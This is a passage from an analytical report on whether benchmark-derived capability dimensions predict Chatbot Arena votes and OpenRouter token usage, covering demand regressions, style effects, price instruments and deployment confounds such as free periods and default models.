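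Errors in the ratings matter much less here. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena. But swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of 13 changes the rank correlation by at most 0.07.

### What blind votes still reflect

**Style.** *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses about 115,000 Arena comparisons to estimate how accuracy, style and the model's identity affect votes. A language model scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. Accuracy had the largest effect, but a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one wins 60% of the time. The average voter slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% of voters prefer one without.

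In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tried to remove the influence of style statistically from the rankings on Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but it did not bring the ranking closer to benchmarks. Across 38 models, the correlation with Epoch AI's general capability index fell from 0.72 to 0.64. One possible reason is that better models also organize their answers better, so the adjustment removes some real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that separating style from quality would take an experiment that varies the presentation while keeping the content fixed.

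Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded most work with long documents. Its users lean toward developers, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

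Voters want different things from different prompts, which affects how a dimension should be interpreted. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, found that voters prefer models with higher coding-benchmark scores on math and coding prompts. On writing, casual conversation and information-seeking prompts, they prefer models with lower coding scores, other things equal. A coding dimension could therefore correlate positively with the ratings in one year and not at all in another, only because people asked about different things. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise criticizes leaderboards for treating a ranking as fixed when performance varies with the prompt.

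**Who votes.** LMArena's public data from April to July 2025 contain no demographic information, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), so researchers can only group the votes by prompt language. Voting is also voluntary, and people who vote may differ from those who don't.

The same voters can also become harsher over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes comparing pairs of unchanged models. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total over the whole period, but their share for a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters also became harsher. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. Ratings based on which answer won are therefore a safer criterion than the share of answers that voters found acceptable.

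**Training for the votes.** Developers can tune their models to what Arena's visitors ask. In an experiment reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers trained three versions of a model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with the most. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, did not improve. Arena objected that a language model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment didn't directly test human votes. The objection is fair, but training on the site's prompts could still plausibly please its visitors more than it improves a model in general. A dimension that predicts the ratings might then partly measure how much developers trained their models for Arena.

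### When are the votes to blame?

Under the explanations in the table of eight factors, no correlation could count against a label. A high correlation means voters reward the skill, one near zero means they overlook it or their prompts don't call for it, and a negative one means they penalize it. Maimon and colleagues compare methods in a similar way. They take the factor average's lead over the principal components as evidence for factor analysis, but when the plain average does better still, they conclude that a narrow set of tasks drives the votes.

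They could still be right that votes miss some skills. They point out that the tasks behind "Precision & fidelity" and "Grad-level reasoning" rise and fall together across models, so these factors are not just noise, though this doesn't show that the names are right. They also argue that voters favor fluent, brief and confident answers over qualities that take effort to check. Fradkin and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that the average voter picks an answer with an accuracy score of 7 over one with a score of 3 about 73% of the time, but picks a 10 over a 7 only 57% of the time. They also estimate that 16% of users put no weight on accuracy at all. But the claim about brevity looks wrong, since longer answers tend to win.

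Even if voters rarely notice small errors, a correlation across models can be strong because each model's rating combines thousands of votes. A model that wins 57% of its comparisons against another leads it by about 49 rating points. But making answers one standard deviation longer raises a model's rating by about 70 points, so a difference in style could easily hide a difference in precision.

There is more direct evidence that votes can register graduate-level reasoning. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, has the largest loading on that factor. Maimon and colleagues found that it correlates only weakly with Arena ratings, but Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between its hardest subset and the unadjusted Compar:IA ranking, across 32 models. Caoui also found that voters prefer models with higher scores on a group of knowledge benchmarks that includes GPQA,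 whatever the type of prompt. These results could mean only that voters like generally capable models, which also do well on GPQA. Still, the small sample or a poor label seems a likelier explanation for the 0.29 than an inability of votes to register this kind of reasoning.

The negative correlation for "Entailment & bias" (−0.81) is large enough to need an explanation, even with only 13 models. Maimon and colleagues suggest that models with this skill give cautious, rigid answers. But the models that score highest on the factor include Falcon-7B-Instruct and Koala, small chat models from 2023 that voters might dislike for many other reasons. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that tentative wording lowers an answer's chance of winning only from 50% to about 48%. Caution may contribute, but it probably doesn't account for a correlation this large.

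An analyst can test whether the votes are at fault by stating in advance where the correlations should change. If voters overlook graduate-level reasoning because they can't check it, that factor should predict scientists' votes on questions in their own field much better than it predicts votes on casual chat. It should also predict the scientists' votes better than the other seven factors do. If long-document comprehension correlates weakly with votes because few prompts test it, the correlation should rise with prompt length. And if voters dislike caution, the correlation for "Entailment & bias" should move toward zero in comparisons where neither answer hedges or refuses.

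Some of these tests need no new votes. The public Arena data record the length of each prompt and flag refusals, and Fradkin and colleagues have shown how to measure hedging. An analyst would have to write down the predictions before looking at the results and use far more than 13 models. If the graduate-level factor still failed to predict the scientists' votes, the analyst could no longer blame voters who can't check the answers, and would have reason to doubt the factor's label.

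## Marketplace usage as a test of measured capability

Arena's voters judge one pair of answers at a time for free, whereas OpenRouter's customers pay for most of what they use, rely on the models for their own work, and can switch at any time. Zhang and colleagues compared the benchmark performance of 261 models with these customers' choices over more than two years. More capable models had much larger shares of usage, even after accounting for price. However, the study measured capability with a single number, so we learn little from it about which abilities customers want.

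### What OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter's published token counts include prompt tokens (the text a customer sends) and completion tokens (the text the model writes), but exclude requests that customers keep private. OpenRouter's charts don't show revenue, so Zhang and colleagues estimated it by multiplying each model version's tokens by its posted prices. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

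A model's share of usage can depend heavily on how usage is measured. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 47% of the tokens but 83% of the revenue from paid models. In late October 2026, Jev 1.13 received 603 million requests in the 10,000-token context bracket, more than any other named model, but wasn't in the top ten by tokens. Token counts also give extra weight to programming, because programming requests often contain more than 20,000 input tokens. The average across all uses was about 6,000 in late 2025 (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, *State of AI*, 2025).

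### Who the customers are

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's language-model tokens. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many at young startups. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, people who use a developer's own product (such as ChatGPT), and anyone who runs a small open model on their own hardware.

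The average OpenRouter account in Borri and colleagues' data used more than five models over a period of up to 28 months. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud service used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their traffic to one model. The periods differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but OpenRouter's customers probably compare models more actively than most businesses do. That makes their choices better evidence about capability, though less representative of the whole market.

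Aubakirova and colleagues analyzed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic to find out what people use the models for. They had no access to the text. OpenRouter runs an automatic classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who agreed to this in return for a discount. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters, so it can misjudge a long request that changes subject.

Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. Among open models, whose weights anyone can download, roleplay was the largest use, accounting for more than half of tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models are popular for roleplay partly because they have fewer content restrictions. A general capability dimension doesn't measure what a model is willing to write, but some customers may choose a model for that reason.

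### Capability and price across uses

Demirer and colleagues matched OpenRouter's data to the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from Artificial Analysis. In November and early December 2025, the token-weighted average score of the models customers used was 0.51 for programming and 0.47 for science, but 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Prices varied more. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens for search engine optimization and $0.17 for translation.

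Most customers weren't using the best model available. In December 2025, the top model scored above 0.7, but about 90% of tokens went to models scoring 0.6 or less. We would expect this if many customers want a good enough model at a low price. An analyst who ignored price could therefore underestimate how much customers value capability.

The index also seems to miss things customers pay for. Open models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score and similar features, but closed models handled most of the tokens. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may overlook real differences in ability, or that weaker brands, privacy concerns or poorer support may put customers off open models.

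They also estimated that when several companies host the same open model, a 10% higher price goes with about 10% fewer tokens. This comparison holds the model's ability fixed, so it can't measure how much more customers would pay for a better model. Some of the response to price comes from OpenRouter's software, which picks a host for customers who don't choose one.

### The rise and fall of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

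A model version's usage share can change after release even though its capability is fixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025. Anthropic released its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on February 24, and within four weeks the older version had lost three quarters of its share, although its price had not changed. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's daily tokens fell almost one for one as those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose, while those of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed.

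Usage share depends on a model's capability relative to the other models on sale at the time. Token totals for a whole year would be low for strong models that came out late in the year or soon had better rivals. Comparing models within the same week avoids this problem.

A model's share could also fall because the applications that use it shrink while others grow. Zhang and colleagues checked this with data on 277 applications, such as coding tools and chat apps, for the most capable versions in each version's first six months. The decline within applications accounted for slightly more than the whole fall in share, and applications that relied on older versions grew a little faster than the rest. The falls therefore mostly reflect applications switching models, as a test of capability requires.

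### The demand equation

Zhang and colleagues built their capability scale from Artificial Analysis's benchmark results, using a factor model with one dimension:

$$y_{ib} = \alpha_b + \ell_b k_i + e_{ib}$$

Here $y_{ib}$ is version $i$'s score on test $b$, $\alpha_b$ is the test's baseline, $\ell_b$ is its loading, $k_i$ is the version's capability and $e_{ib}$ is the error. They fitted this equation to 733 versions and 40 tests. GPT-4o from May 2024 is the zero point, and one unit is one standard deviation of capability among models with a price. The equation has only one capability dimension, so there are no axes to rotate. They also required every loading to be positive, so the scale is a general dimension by design.

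The scale fits the test scores well. For the median test, actual and fitted scores correlate at 0.88, so capability accounts for about 77% of the variance. The model treats the other 23% as noise, although some of it could reflect a second dimension. One of the 40 tests is the Chatbot Arena rating, so the scale slightly reflects human preference.

They then related capability to usage with this equation:

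$$\ln\frac{s_{it}}{s_{0t}} = \theta k_i - \lambda \ln p_{it} + \sum_j \beta_j x_{ijt} + d_f + w_t + u_{it}$$

- $s_{it}$ is version $i$'s share of all OpenRouter tokens in week $t$. $s_{0t}$ is the combined share of everything outside the comparison, mainly free versions and small models without benchmark scores.
- $\theta$ measures how strongly share rises with capability $k_i$.
- $p_{it}$ is the price per token, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly share falls as price rises.
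- $x_{ijt}$ stands for four other characteristics, numbered by $j$: speed, the length of text the model can handle, whether it is a reasoning model, and whether its weights are open. Each has its own coefficient $\beta_j$.
- $d_f$ is an effect for the version's developer $f$, which absorbs anything its versions have in common, such as a trusted brand.
- $w_t$ is an effect for the week, which absorbs changes that affect every version equally.
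- $u_{it}$ is whatever remains unexplained.

The estimate of $\theta$ is 2.74, with a standard error of 0.37. If one developer sells two versions in the same week, at the same price and with the same other characteristics, and one is a standard deviation more capable, the equation predicts that its share will be $e^{2.74}$, or about 15, times as large as the other's. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is about 7 to 32.

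A gap of one standard deviation is large for this comparison. After the controls, versions from the same developer typically differ by 0.45 standard deviations, which corresponds to about a 3.4-fold difference in share. Because of the logarithms, the difference between 0.001% and 0.01% of tokens counts as much as the difference between 1% and 10%. The ten largest versions bring in 88% of paid revenue in a typical week, so most of the 261 versions in the regression are small. The result therefore describes what separates obscure models from moderately popular ones at least as much as what puts a model at the top.

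### Why the price estimate is unreliable

Developers charge more for models they expect people to want, so price is linked to qualities that the benchmarks miss. Economists usually deal with this by finding an *instrument*, something that changes the price but has no other connection to demand. Zhang and colleagues tried two main instruments, and neither worked.

The first instrument was DeepSeek's release of two very cheap models around January 2025, which might have forced expensive rivals to cut their prices. Posted prices barely moved, so the instrument ended up measuring how expensive each version already was. When the researchers repeated the calculation for 26 different eight-week periods, they got similar results, with the DeepSeek period's result in the middle of the range. The second instrument was the cost of hosting other models of similar size. It predicted which versions were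 expensive but not when a version's price would change.

The main estimates are therefore ordinary correlations with controls, even though they formally use the first instrument. They are 2.74 for capability and 0.69 for price, and a regression without the instrument gives almost the same numbers, 2.69 and 0.66.

The price coefficient is probably too low. At 0.69, doubling the price goes with a 38% smaller share, so developers could increase revenue by raising prices, and they would probably have done so already. The estimates also imply that a version one standard deviation more capable could be priced about 53 times as high and keep the same share, which is hard to believe. Zhang and colleagues find higher price coefficients from other evidence, up to about 2. With a price coefficient of 1.87 and the same capability coefficient, the price multiple falls from 53 to about 4.

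### Does the capability result hold up?

The capability coefficient is much more stable than the price coefficient. The table lists four changes to the analysis, each with the original method's result on the same data.

| Change | New coefficient | Original method |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effect for each developer in each quarter | 2.88 | 2.74 |
| Capability from knowledge tests only | 2.48 | 2.75 |
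| Capability from agentic tests only | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| Epoch AI's general capability index | 2.05 | 1.85 |

The first row allows for a developer's popularity changing over time. If Anthropic became fashionable just as its models improved, the effect of fashion on usage might appear in the main analysis as an effect of capability. The coefficient hardly changes with this adjustment. The last row uses an index from a different evaluator with a different set of benchmarks. It covers only 93 versions, and both coefficients are lower for that group.

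The middle rows bear most directly on which ability customers want. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower coefficients to the noise in scales built from fewer tests, which is plausible. Agentic tests did not predict usage better than knowledge tests, even though much of OpenRouter's traffic comes from coding agents. But the researchers used the two scales in separate regressions. Because models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on the other, each scale would predict usage even if customers cared about only one of the abilities. Putting both scales in the same regression would be more informative.

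Other qualities could still explain part of the result. For example, more reliable models may also score well on benchmarks. Adding speed and the other measured characteristics raises the capability coefficient slightly, from 2.57 to 2.69, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that unmeasured characteristics are unlikely to explain it away. That argument assumes that unmeasured characteristics behave like the measured ones, and we don't know whether reliability does.

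One result fits the theory poorly. If customers choose models for their capability, an existing model should lose more share when its new rival is stronger. But across 18,347 pairs of an existing version and a comparable new rival, the share lost over eight weeks didn't depend on how capable the rival was or how much share it won. Zhang and colleagues point out that about three comparable models arrive in each eight-week period, which makes their effects hard to separate. The explanation is reasonable, but it means the evidence for the capability effect comes from comparing models with each other, not from watching what happens after a release.

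### Differences between uses

Zhang and colleagues also estimated a separate capability coefficient for each of OpenRouter's twelve uses. The first column of coefficients below covers April 2024 to May 2025, and the second adds data up to October 2026. A frontier version is one in the top tenth for capability when it arrives. The last two columns show how much a frontier version's share falls each week in log points, where a fall of 0.08 is about 8%.

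| Use | Share of tokens | Coefficient to May 2025 | Coefficient, all weeks | Actual weekly fall | Predicted weekly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 3.03 | 1.93 | 0.081 | 0.059 |
| Technology | 21.7% | 2.06 | 1.02 | 0.049 | 0.042 |
| Science | 10.3% | 1.73 | 0.69 | 0.047 | 0.039 |
| Roleplay | 9.7% | 2.23 | 0.62 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 2.20 | 0.65 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
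| Academia | 1.2% | 2.07 | 0.63 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 1.51 | 0.39 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Translation | 0.9% | 1.83 | 0.22 | 0.000 | 0.032 |
| Health | 0.8% | 1.59 | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.032 |
| Marketing | 0.8% | 1.67 | 0.31 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| Marketing/SEO | 0.3% | 1.82 | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.019 | 0.011 |

Capability matters most in programming and least in trivia. This makes sense because a coding agent's mistake may ruin hours of work, while most models can answer a simple trivia question. The ten uses in between are hard to tell apart because most of the standard errors are between 0.4 and 0.5.

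All the coefficients drop when the later weeks are added. Much of the drop comes from a change in the data. The tables up to May 2025 list every model in each use, but the later ones list only the fifty most used. Weak models therefore stay in the later data only if they are popular, which makes capability seem to matter less than it does. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues prefer the earlier figures.

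They also report that the coefficient for OpenRouter as a whole fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterward, which they interpret as a real decline. They suggest it fell because traffic became concentrated on a few top models that differ little in capability. But the standard error of the earlier figure is 0.68, larger than the drop, so there may have been no decline.

**Predicting how fast shares fall.** The demand equation implies that a model loses share as its rivals improve. For each use $c$, the predicted weekly fall is

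$$\text{fall}_c = \theta_c\,(1-\bar s_c)\,g_c$$

where $\theta_c$ is the capability coefficient, $\bar s_c$ the average share of a frontier version and $g_c$ the weekly growth in the average capability of the paid models that customers use. In programming, this average grows by 1.04 standard deviations a year, or 0.02 a week. Multiplying by 3.03 gives 0.061, and adjusting for the version's own share brings this down to 0.059. The actual fall is 0.081, so the typical frontier version loses half its share of programming tokens in about nine weeks.

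Zhang and colleagues regressed the actual falls on the predicted ones, with the line forced through zero, and found a slope of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. For versions that arrived after May 2025, the slope was 1.03. The formula gets the average right, which is impressive because none of its numbers were chosen to fit the falls.

However, the slope is weak evidence that the formula explains differences between uses. If the formula had predicted the same fall of 0.035 for every use, the slope would still have been 0.93. The correlation between actual and predicted falls is a better test. It is 0.72 across the twelve uses in the table, but only 0.45 without programming and trivia. With ten uses, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

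Translation is the clear exception. The formula predicts a fall of 0.032 a week, but the data show none. Zhang and colleagues explain that translation customers adopt new models slowly, so a frontier version keeps gaining customers for most of its first year. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12% of translation tokens but only 0.2% of programming tokens.

The capability scale may also be a poor measure of translation ability. None of the eight benchmarks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at the end of 2025 was a translation test. If an older model translates as well as a newer one that is better at math and coding, a translator has no reason to switch. Continued use of older models for translation would suggest that translation is a separate ability, but customers who only want something cheap and adequate would also keep using them.

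### What the study establishes about the general dimension

The study is good evidence that the general dimension predicts what OpenRouter's customers choose, given a model's price and other characteristics. The relationship is large, holds in most of the checks, and appears with two sets of benchmarks from different evaluators. This is much better evidence than correlations from a handful of models. The most capable model won't necessarily be the most popular, since price and other qualities matter too.

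The test uses only one capability dimension, so it provides no evidence that one dimension is distinct from another. Suppose customers care only about coding, and coding ability correlates at 0.8 with the general dimension. The general dimension would then predict usage 80% as well as coding ability does, and an analyst with only the general dimension would see a strong relationship.

The coefficients by use don't solve this problem, because each one measures the response to the same general scale. Programming may have the highest coefficient because programmers care more about ability of every kind, or because the scale contains so many coding and agentic tests that it works best as a measure of programming ability. Both explanations fit the table, but they would lead to different labels for the dimension.

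Like any study of usage data, this one also can't show what causes the benchmark scores. Even the effect of capability on usage is uncertain, because customers may be choosing models by their scores. By October 2026, OpenRouter's rankings page displayed benchmark results from Artificial Analysis, whose tests also went into the capability scale. If customers picked the models with the best published scores, the coefficient would be large even if the scores measured nothing useful. Their continued use of those models for paid work suggests that the scores measure something useful, but it would help to compare customers who read benchmark tables with those who run their own tests.

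### A proposal for testing two dimensions

OpenRouter's data could support a more demanding test, which the rest of this section proposes. A single criterion cannot fix the axes of a two-dimensional model, but OpenRouter's data include shares in twelve uses, and each can serve as a criterion. A general search of papers on demand for language models found no study that has tried this, although a more targeted search might find one.

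The analyst would replace the single capability score with a model's factor scores on two uncorrelated, standardized dimensions, $f_{i1}$ and $f_{i2}$. For each use $c$, the capability term in the demand equation becomes

$$a_c f_{i1} + b_c f_{i2}$$

and the other terms stay as they are, with a separate effect for each use in each week. As in property fitting, the two coefficients form an arrow, which points toward the mix of abilities that customers want for that use. A longer arrow means that they care more about it. Rotating the axes changes neither the lengths of the twelve arrows nor the angles between them.

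We can first test whether the arrows all point the same way. If programming has coefficients of 3 and 1 and translation has 1.5 and 0.5, programmers and translators want the same mix of capabilities, and programmers care about it twice as much. One capability number could then describe demand in both uses. If translation instead has 1.5 and −0.5, the arrows are 37 degrees apart and the two groups want different mixes. Describing twelve arrows takes 24 numbers if they can point anywhere, but only 13 (one angle and twelve lengths) if they all point the same way. We can therefore test the one-direction explanation against eleven predictions.

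If the directions differ, the analyst can use them to test the labels given to the axes. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's "domain lean" axis has coding and long-context tests on one side. If that label is right, the arrow for programming should lean further toward that side than the arrow for trivia. The analyst should write down a prediction like this for each of the twelve uses before seeing any results, and fix the axes using only the benchmark scores.

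The developer effects would be especially useful for "Claudiness". If programmers simply like Anthropic, its developer effect absorbs that preference. If they want the skills at the Claude end of the dimension, versions from Anthropic and other developers alike should gain programming share as they move toward that end. This test only works if versions from the same developer differ enough on the second dimension. If nearly all the variation is between Claude models and everything else, the data can't separate the two explanations.

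Price is likely to cause the most trouble. Zhang and colleagues had to assume that customers respond to price equally in all twelve uses, because their single instrument couldn't identify a separate response for each. But the prices customers pay suggest that translators may be much more sensitive to price than people doing search engine optimization. If models at one end of the second dimension are also cheaper, the translation arrow will lean toward that end even if translators have no interest in the skills there.

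The twelve uses also provide fewer than twelve independent criteria. Programming and technology probably share many customers, and a single large application could dominate a small use such as trivia. The estimates might also be too imprecise, because with standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5 for one capability coefficient, a second coefficient of 0.5 would be hard to distinguish from zero. The complete tables for each use end in May 2025, so waiting for more data won't help unless OpenRouter publishes full tables again.

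An easier first step would be to put the existing knowledge and agentic scales into the same twelve equations. The researchers chose the tests for each scale in advance, so there are no axes to rotate. If the scales measure separate abilities that customers care about, the agentic coefficient should be larger relative to the knowledge coefficient in programming than in trivia. If the ratio is about the same in both, there would be little reason to expect two estimated dimensions to give a clearer answer.

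## Deployment choices that move usage

A second dimension can have a large coefficient in a regression that predicts usage even if customers don't care about it. This error, called *omitted-variable bias*, happens when the analyst leaves out something that raises usage and is correlated with the dimension, such as a free launch period.

### How a dimension gets a false coefficient

Let $f$ be the models' factor scores on the second dimension. Let $a$ be their deployment advantage, meaning how much price, default placement and access favor each model. Both are standardized to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they correlate at 0.5. Suppose usage $u$ depends on the advantage with a coefficient of 1 and doesn't depend on the dimension at all:

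$$u = 0 \cdot f + 1 \cdot a + e$$

The error $e$ is unrelated to both. An analyst with no data on $a$ regresses usage on $f$ alone. The slope of that regression is the covariance of usage with the dimension, divided by the dimension's variance:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,f)+\mathrm{Cov}(e,f)}{1} = 0.5 + 0 = 0.5$$

The regression can still predict usage, but it isn't evidence that customers want the ability the dimension is named after. Collecting data on more models doesn't help, since it only narrows the confidence interval around 0.5.

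If the true coefficients are $\beta$ for the dimension and $\gamma$ for the advantage, and the dimension and the advantage have correlation $r$, the regression slope is $\beta + \gamma r$. The bias, $\gamma r$, can therefore also hide a real effect. If $\beta$ were $-0.5$ in this example, customers would avoid what the dimension measures, but the slope would be zero.

Adding $a$ to the regression gives the right coefficients, 0 for the dimension and 1 for $a$, but only if the analyst measures $a$ well. If half the variance in the analyst's measure is noise, the dimension still gets a coefficient of 0.29 instead of 0. Posted prices are one such imperfect measure, since they leave out contracts, free credits and defaults.

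### When the dimension is one developer

This bias is hardest to remove when a dimension mostly separates one developer's models from the rest, as Burnham's second component does with Claude. Anthropic's models share a brand, a sales force, subscription plans and a place in certain coding tools. These all vary with the dimension, so any of them could produce its coefficient.

The usual remedy is to include a separate effect for each developer, as in Zhang and colleagues' demand equation. But comparing models only with others from the same developer also removes most of the variation in the dimension. If 90% of the variance in factor scores is between developers, the comparison relies on the other 10%. With nothing else changed, the standard error would be about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as large, and an analyst with 84 models would need 840 to recover the original precision.

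Errors in the factor scores also matter more. If random error made up 5% of the original variance, it makes up half of the 10% that is left, and the estimated effect will be only about half the real one. So a coefficient near zero after this adjustment is weak evidence that customers don't care about the dimension.

Adjusting for developer may even remove the effect the analyst is looking for. If customers buy Claude models for their agentic coding, Anthropic's developer effect includes demand for that ability as well as brand loyalty, and the regression can't separate them. The analyst must either leave brand loyalty in the dimension's coefficient or risk removing demand for the ability from it.

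*Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (Guo, Bai and Jin, 2025) fits a model of customers' choices to OpenRouter traffic, with an $R^2$ of 0.90. The model gives each service one constant for the value that customers see in it, which the paper describes as "quality/brand". Even if that constant is exactly right for predicting traffic, it doesn't show how much of the value is quality.

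Anonymous releases partly remove the effect of brand on usage. In late October 2026, the model Space Bunny Alpha ranked third on OpenRouter for the previous thirty days, with 46.9 trillion tokens. The site listed its author only as "stealth", so brand probably explains little of that usage, although customers may have guessed who made it. If the developer later put its name on the same model at the same price, the change in usage would roughly measure the name's effect.

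### Free launch periods

Tencent released Hy3 preview on April 22, 2026, and it was free on OpenRouter until May 8. OpenRouter's listing page for the free version, *Tencent* (2026), shows about 160 billion prompt tokens a day. *Model roundup*, a blog post from that time, reported 2.15 trillion tokens a week and dismissed this usage as an effect of the free offer. The same blogger's next post, *I was wrong about Hy3 and other things I learned this week*, reported that usage rose to 2.76 trillion tokens a week at the paid price, and concluded that the real test of a model is whether its usage survives the end of a free period.

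That conclusion may be too generous, because the usage that survived the free period may mostly reflect one customer's decision. The blogger minimaxir (2026) noticed in late May that Hy3 preview was processing over 50% more tokens on OpenRouter than any Claude model, although it scored below other Chinese open models on Tencent's own coding benchmarks. In informal tests, its quality was far below that of Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. It was cheap, but DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about half as much once discounts for repeated input were included. The five largest apps that OpenRouter listed for the model accounted for less than 1% of its activity. minimaxir's best guess was that one large, unidentified app was using it to process data.

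The analyst also has to decide whether to count usage of free versions. In one week of October 2026, the free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash processed 12.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and the paid version processed 1.47 trillion. OpenRouter ranks the two versions separately, but they share a row in the score matrix. Adding their tokens would put the model third for the week, while counting only the paid version would leave it outside the top ten.

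Suppose that, in the invented table of models A to D, model C becomes free and its tokens rise fivefold while the other models' tokens stay the same. The correlation between token share and the general dimension falls from 0.71 to 0.14, and the correlation with the second dimension rises from −0.71 to 0.42. Buyers who seemed to dislike a lean toward math would now seem to like it, even though no benchmark score has changed.

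### Defaults, subscription plans and routing

In September 2025, the coding tool Kilo Code offered the model Grok Code Fast 1 for free, and the model rose sharply in OpenRouter's rankings. minimaxir cites this as an example of the spikes that occur when an app switches its default model. The model was both prominently placed in the tool and free, so we can't tell from the spike how much each contributed.

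Default models probably matter more now that software agents use most of the tokens. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that access keys that behave like agents sent 79% of tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. The average request in October carried 86,200 tokens when it came from an agent and about 3,500 when it came from a person. A company that changes the default model in its coding agent can therefore shift as many tokens as a great many people choosing models for themselves.

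Subscription plans limit choice more directly. When OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models on July 30, 2026, it also specified who could use them in ChatGPT Work and Codex. According to *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, free users get Terra, the mid-range model, while subscribers on the Plus plan and above can choose between Terra and the cheaper Luna. Because free users can't choose Luna, their tokens on Terra are not evidence that they prefer it to Luna.

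Software sometimes sends a request to a different model from the one the customer chose. When Anthropic's Fable 5 refuses a request, it passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Acta Verum's *Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8 vs GPT-5.5 vs Gemini Pro* (2026). If a usage table credits those tokens to Opus 4.8, it overstates customer demand for that model, because a safety rule sent the requests there.

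Routing also decides which company hosts an open-weight model. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests made in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a service that measures hosts and routes requests among them. They found that 77.1% of default routing configurations favored performance, such as speed, over the lowest cost. The share of requests routed this way could be very different, because some configurations may handle far more requests than others. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping and disclose this as a possible conflict of interest.

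This kind of routing needn't change a model's total usage, since the customer has already chosen the model. But it can affect usage indirectly if customers stay with models that have fast hosts. Li and colleagues found that most hosts of popular models charged within 5% of the official price, while speed and the length of text they accepted varied much more. Customers can't use a model for long documents through a host that accepts only short texts, however well the model scores on benchmarks. Having many hosts isn't enough to attract customers, though. QwQ-32B was widely available but got little traffic.

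### How long old versions stay in use

Li and colleagues also found that old versions kept much of their traffic. DeepSeek-V3/R1 still had 32% of requests among the model families they displayed, more than the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. They suggest this is because businesses keep using a version they have tested in their own software, although they didn't follow individual customers over time.

Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports a very different pattern in data from the web-hosting company Vercel, where models have a half-life of six weeks and most traffic goes to models less than two months old. The samples differ in date and kind of customer, but model retirement could also explain some of the gap. Any host can keep offering a model once its developer publishes the weights, but usage of a closed model falls to zero when its developer switches it off, whatever customers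 think of it.

An analyst who ignores model retirement could misjudge what customers want. Some of OpenRouter's translation customers, for example, still use models more than a year old. If developers had withdrawn those models, these customers would have moved to newer and generally more capable ones. Translation would have looked like a use where capability matters more, even though customers' preferences hadn't changed. An analyst can't tell from half-lives or a single table of requests whether customers chose to leave a model or left because it was withdrawn.

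### Discounts as a natural experiment

The same events can help an analyst who knows when they happened. In a *natural experiment*, something outside the researcher's control changes one cause of usage for some models and leaves others alone. A discount or a withdrawal changes access while the model's abilities stay fixed, so it shows how far usage can move for reasons other than capability. For this to work, several conditions have to hold:

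- The change was not a response to the model's ability or to a trend in its usage.
- Nothing else that affects usage changed at the same time.
- A similar model escaped the change and shows what would have happened anyway.
- Customers got the same model before and after.
- Enough separate customers responded that no single one determined the result.

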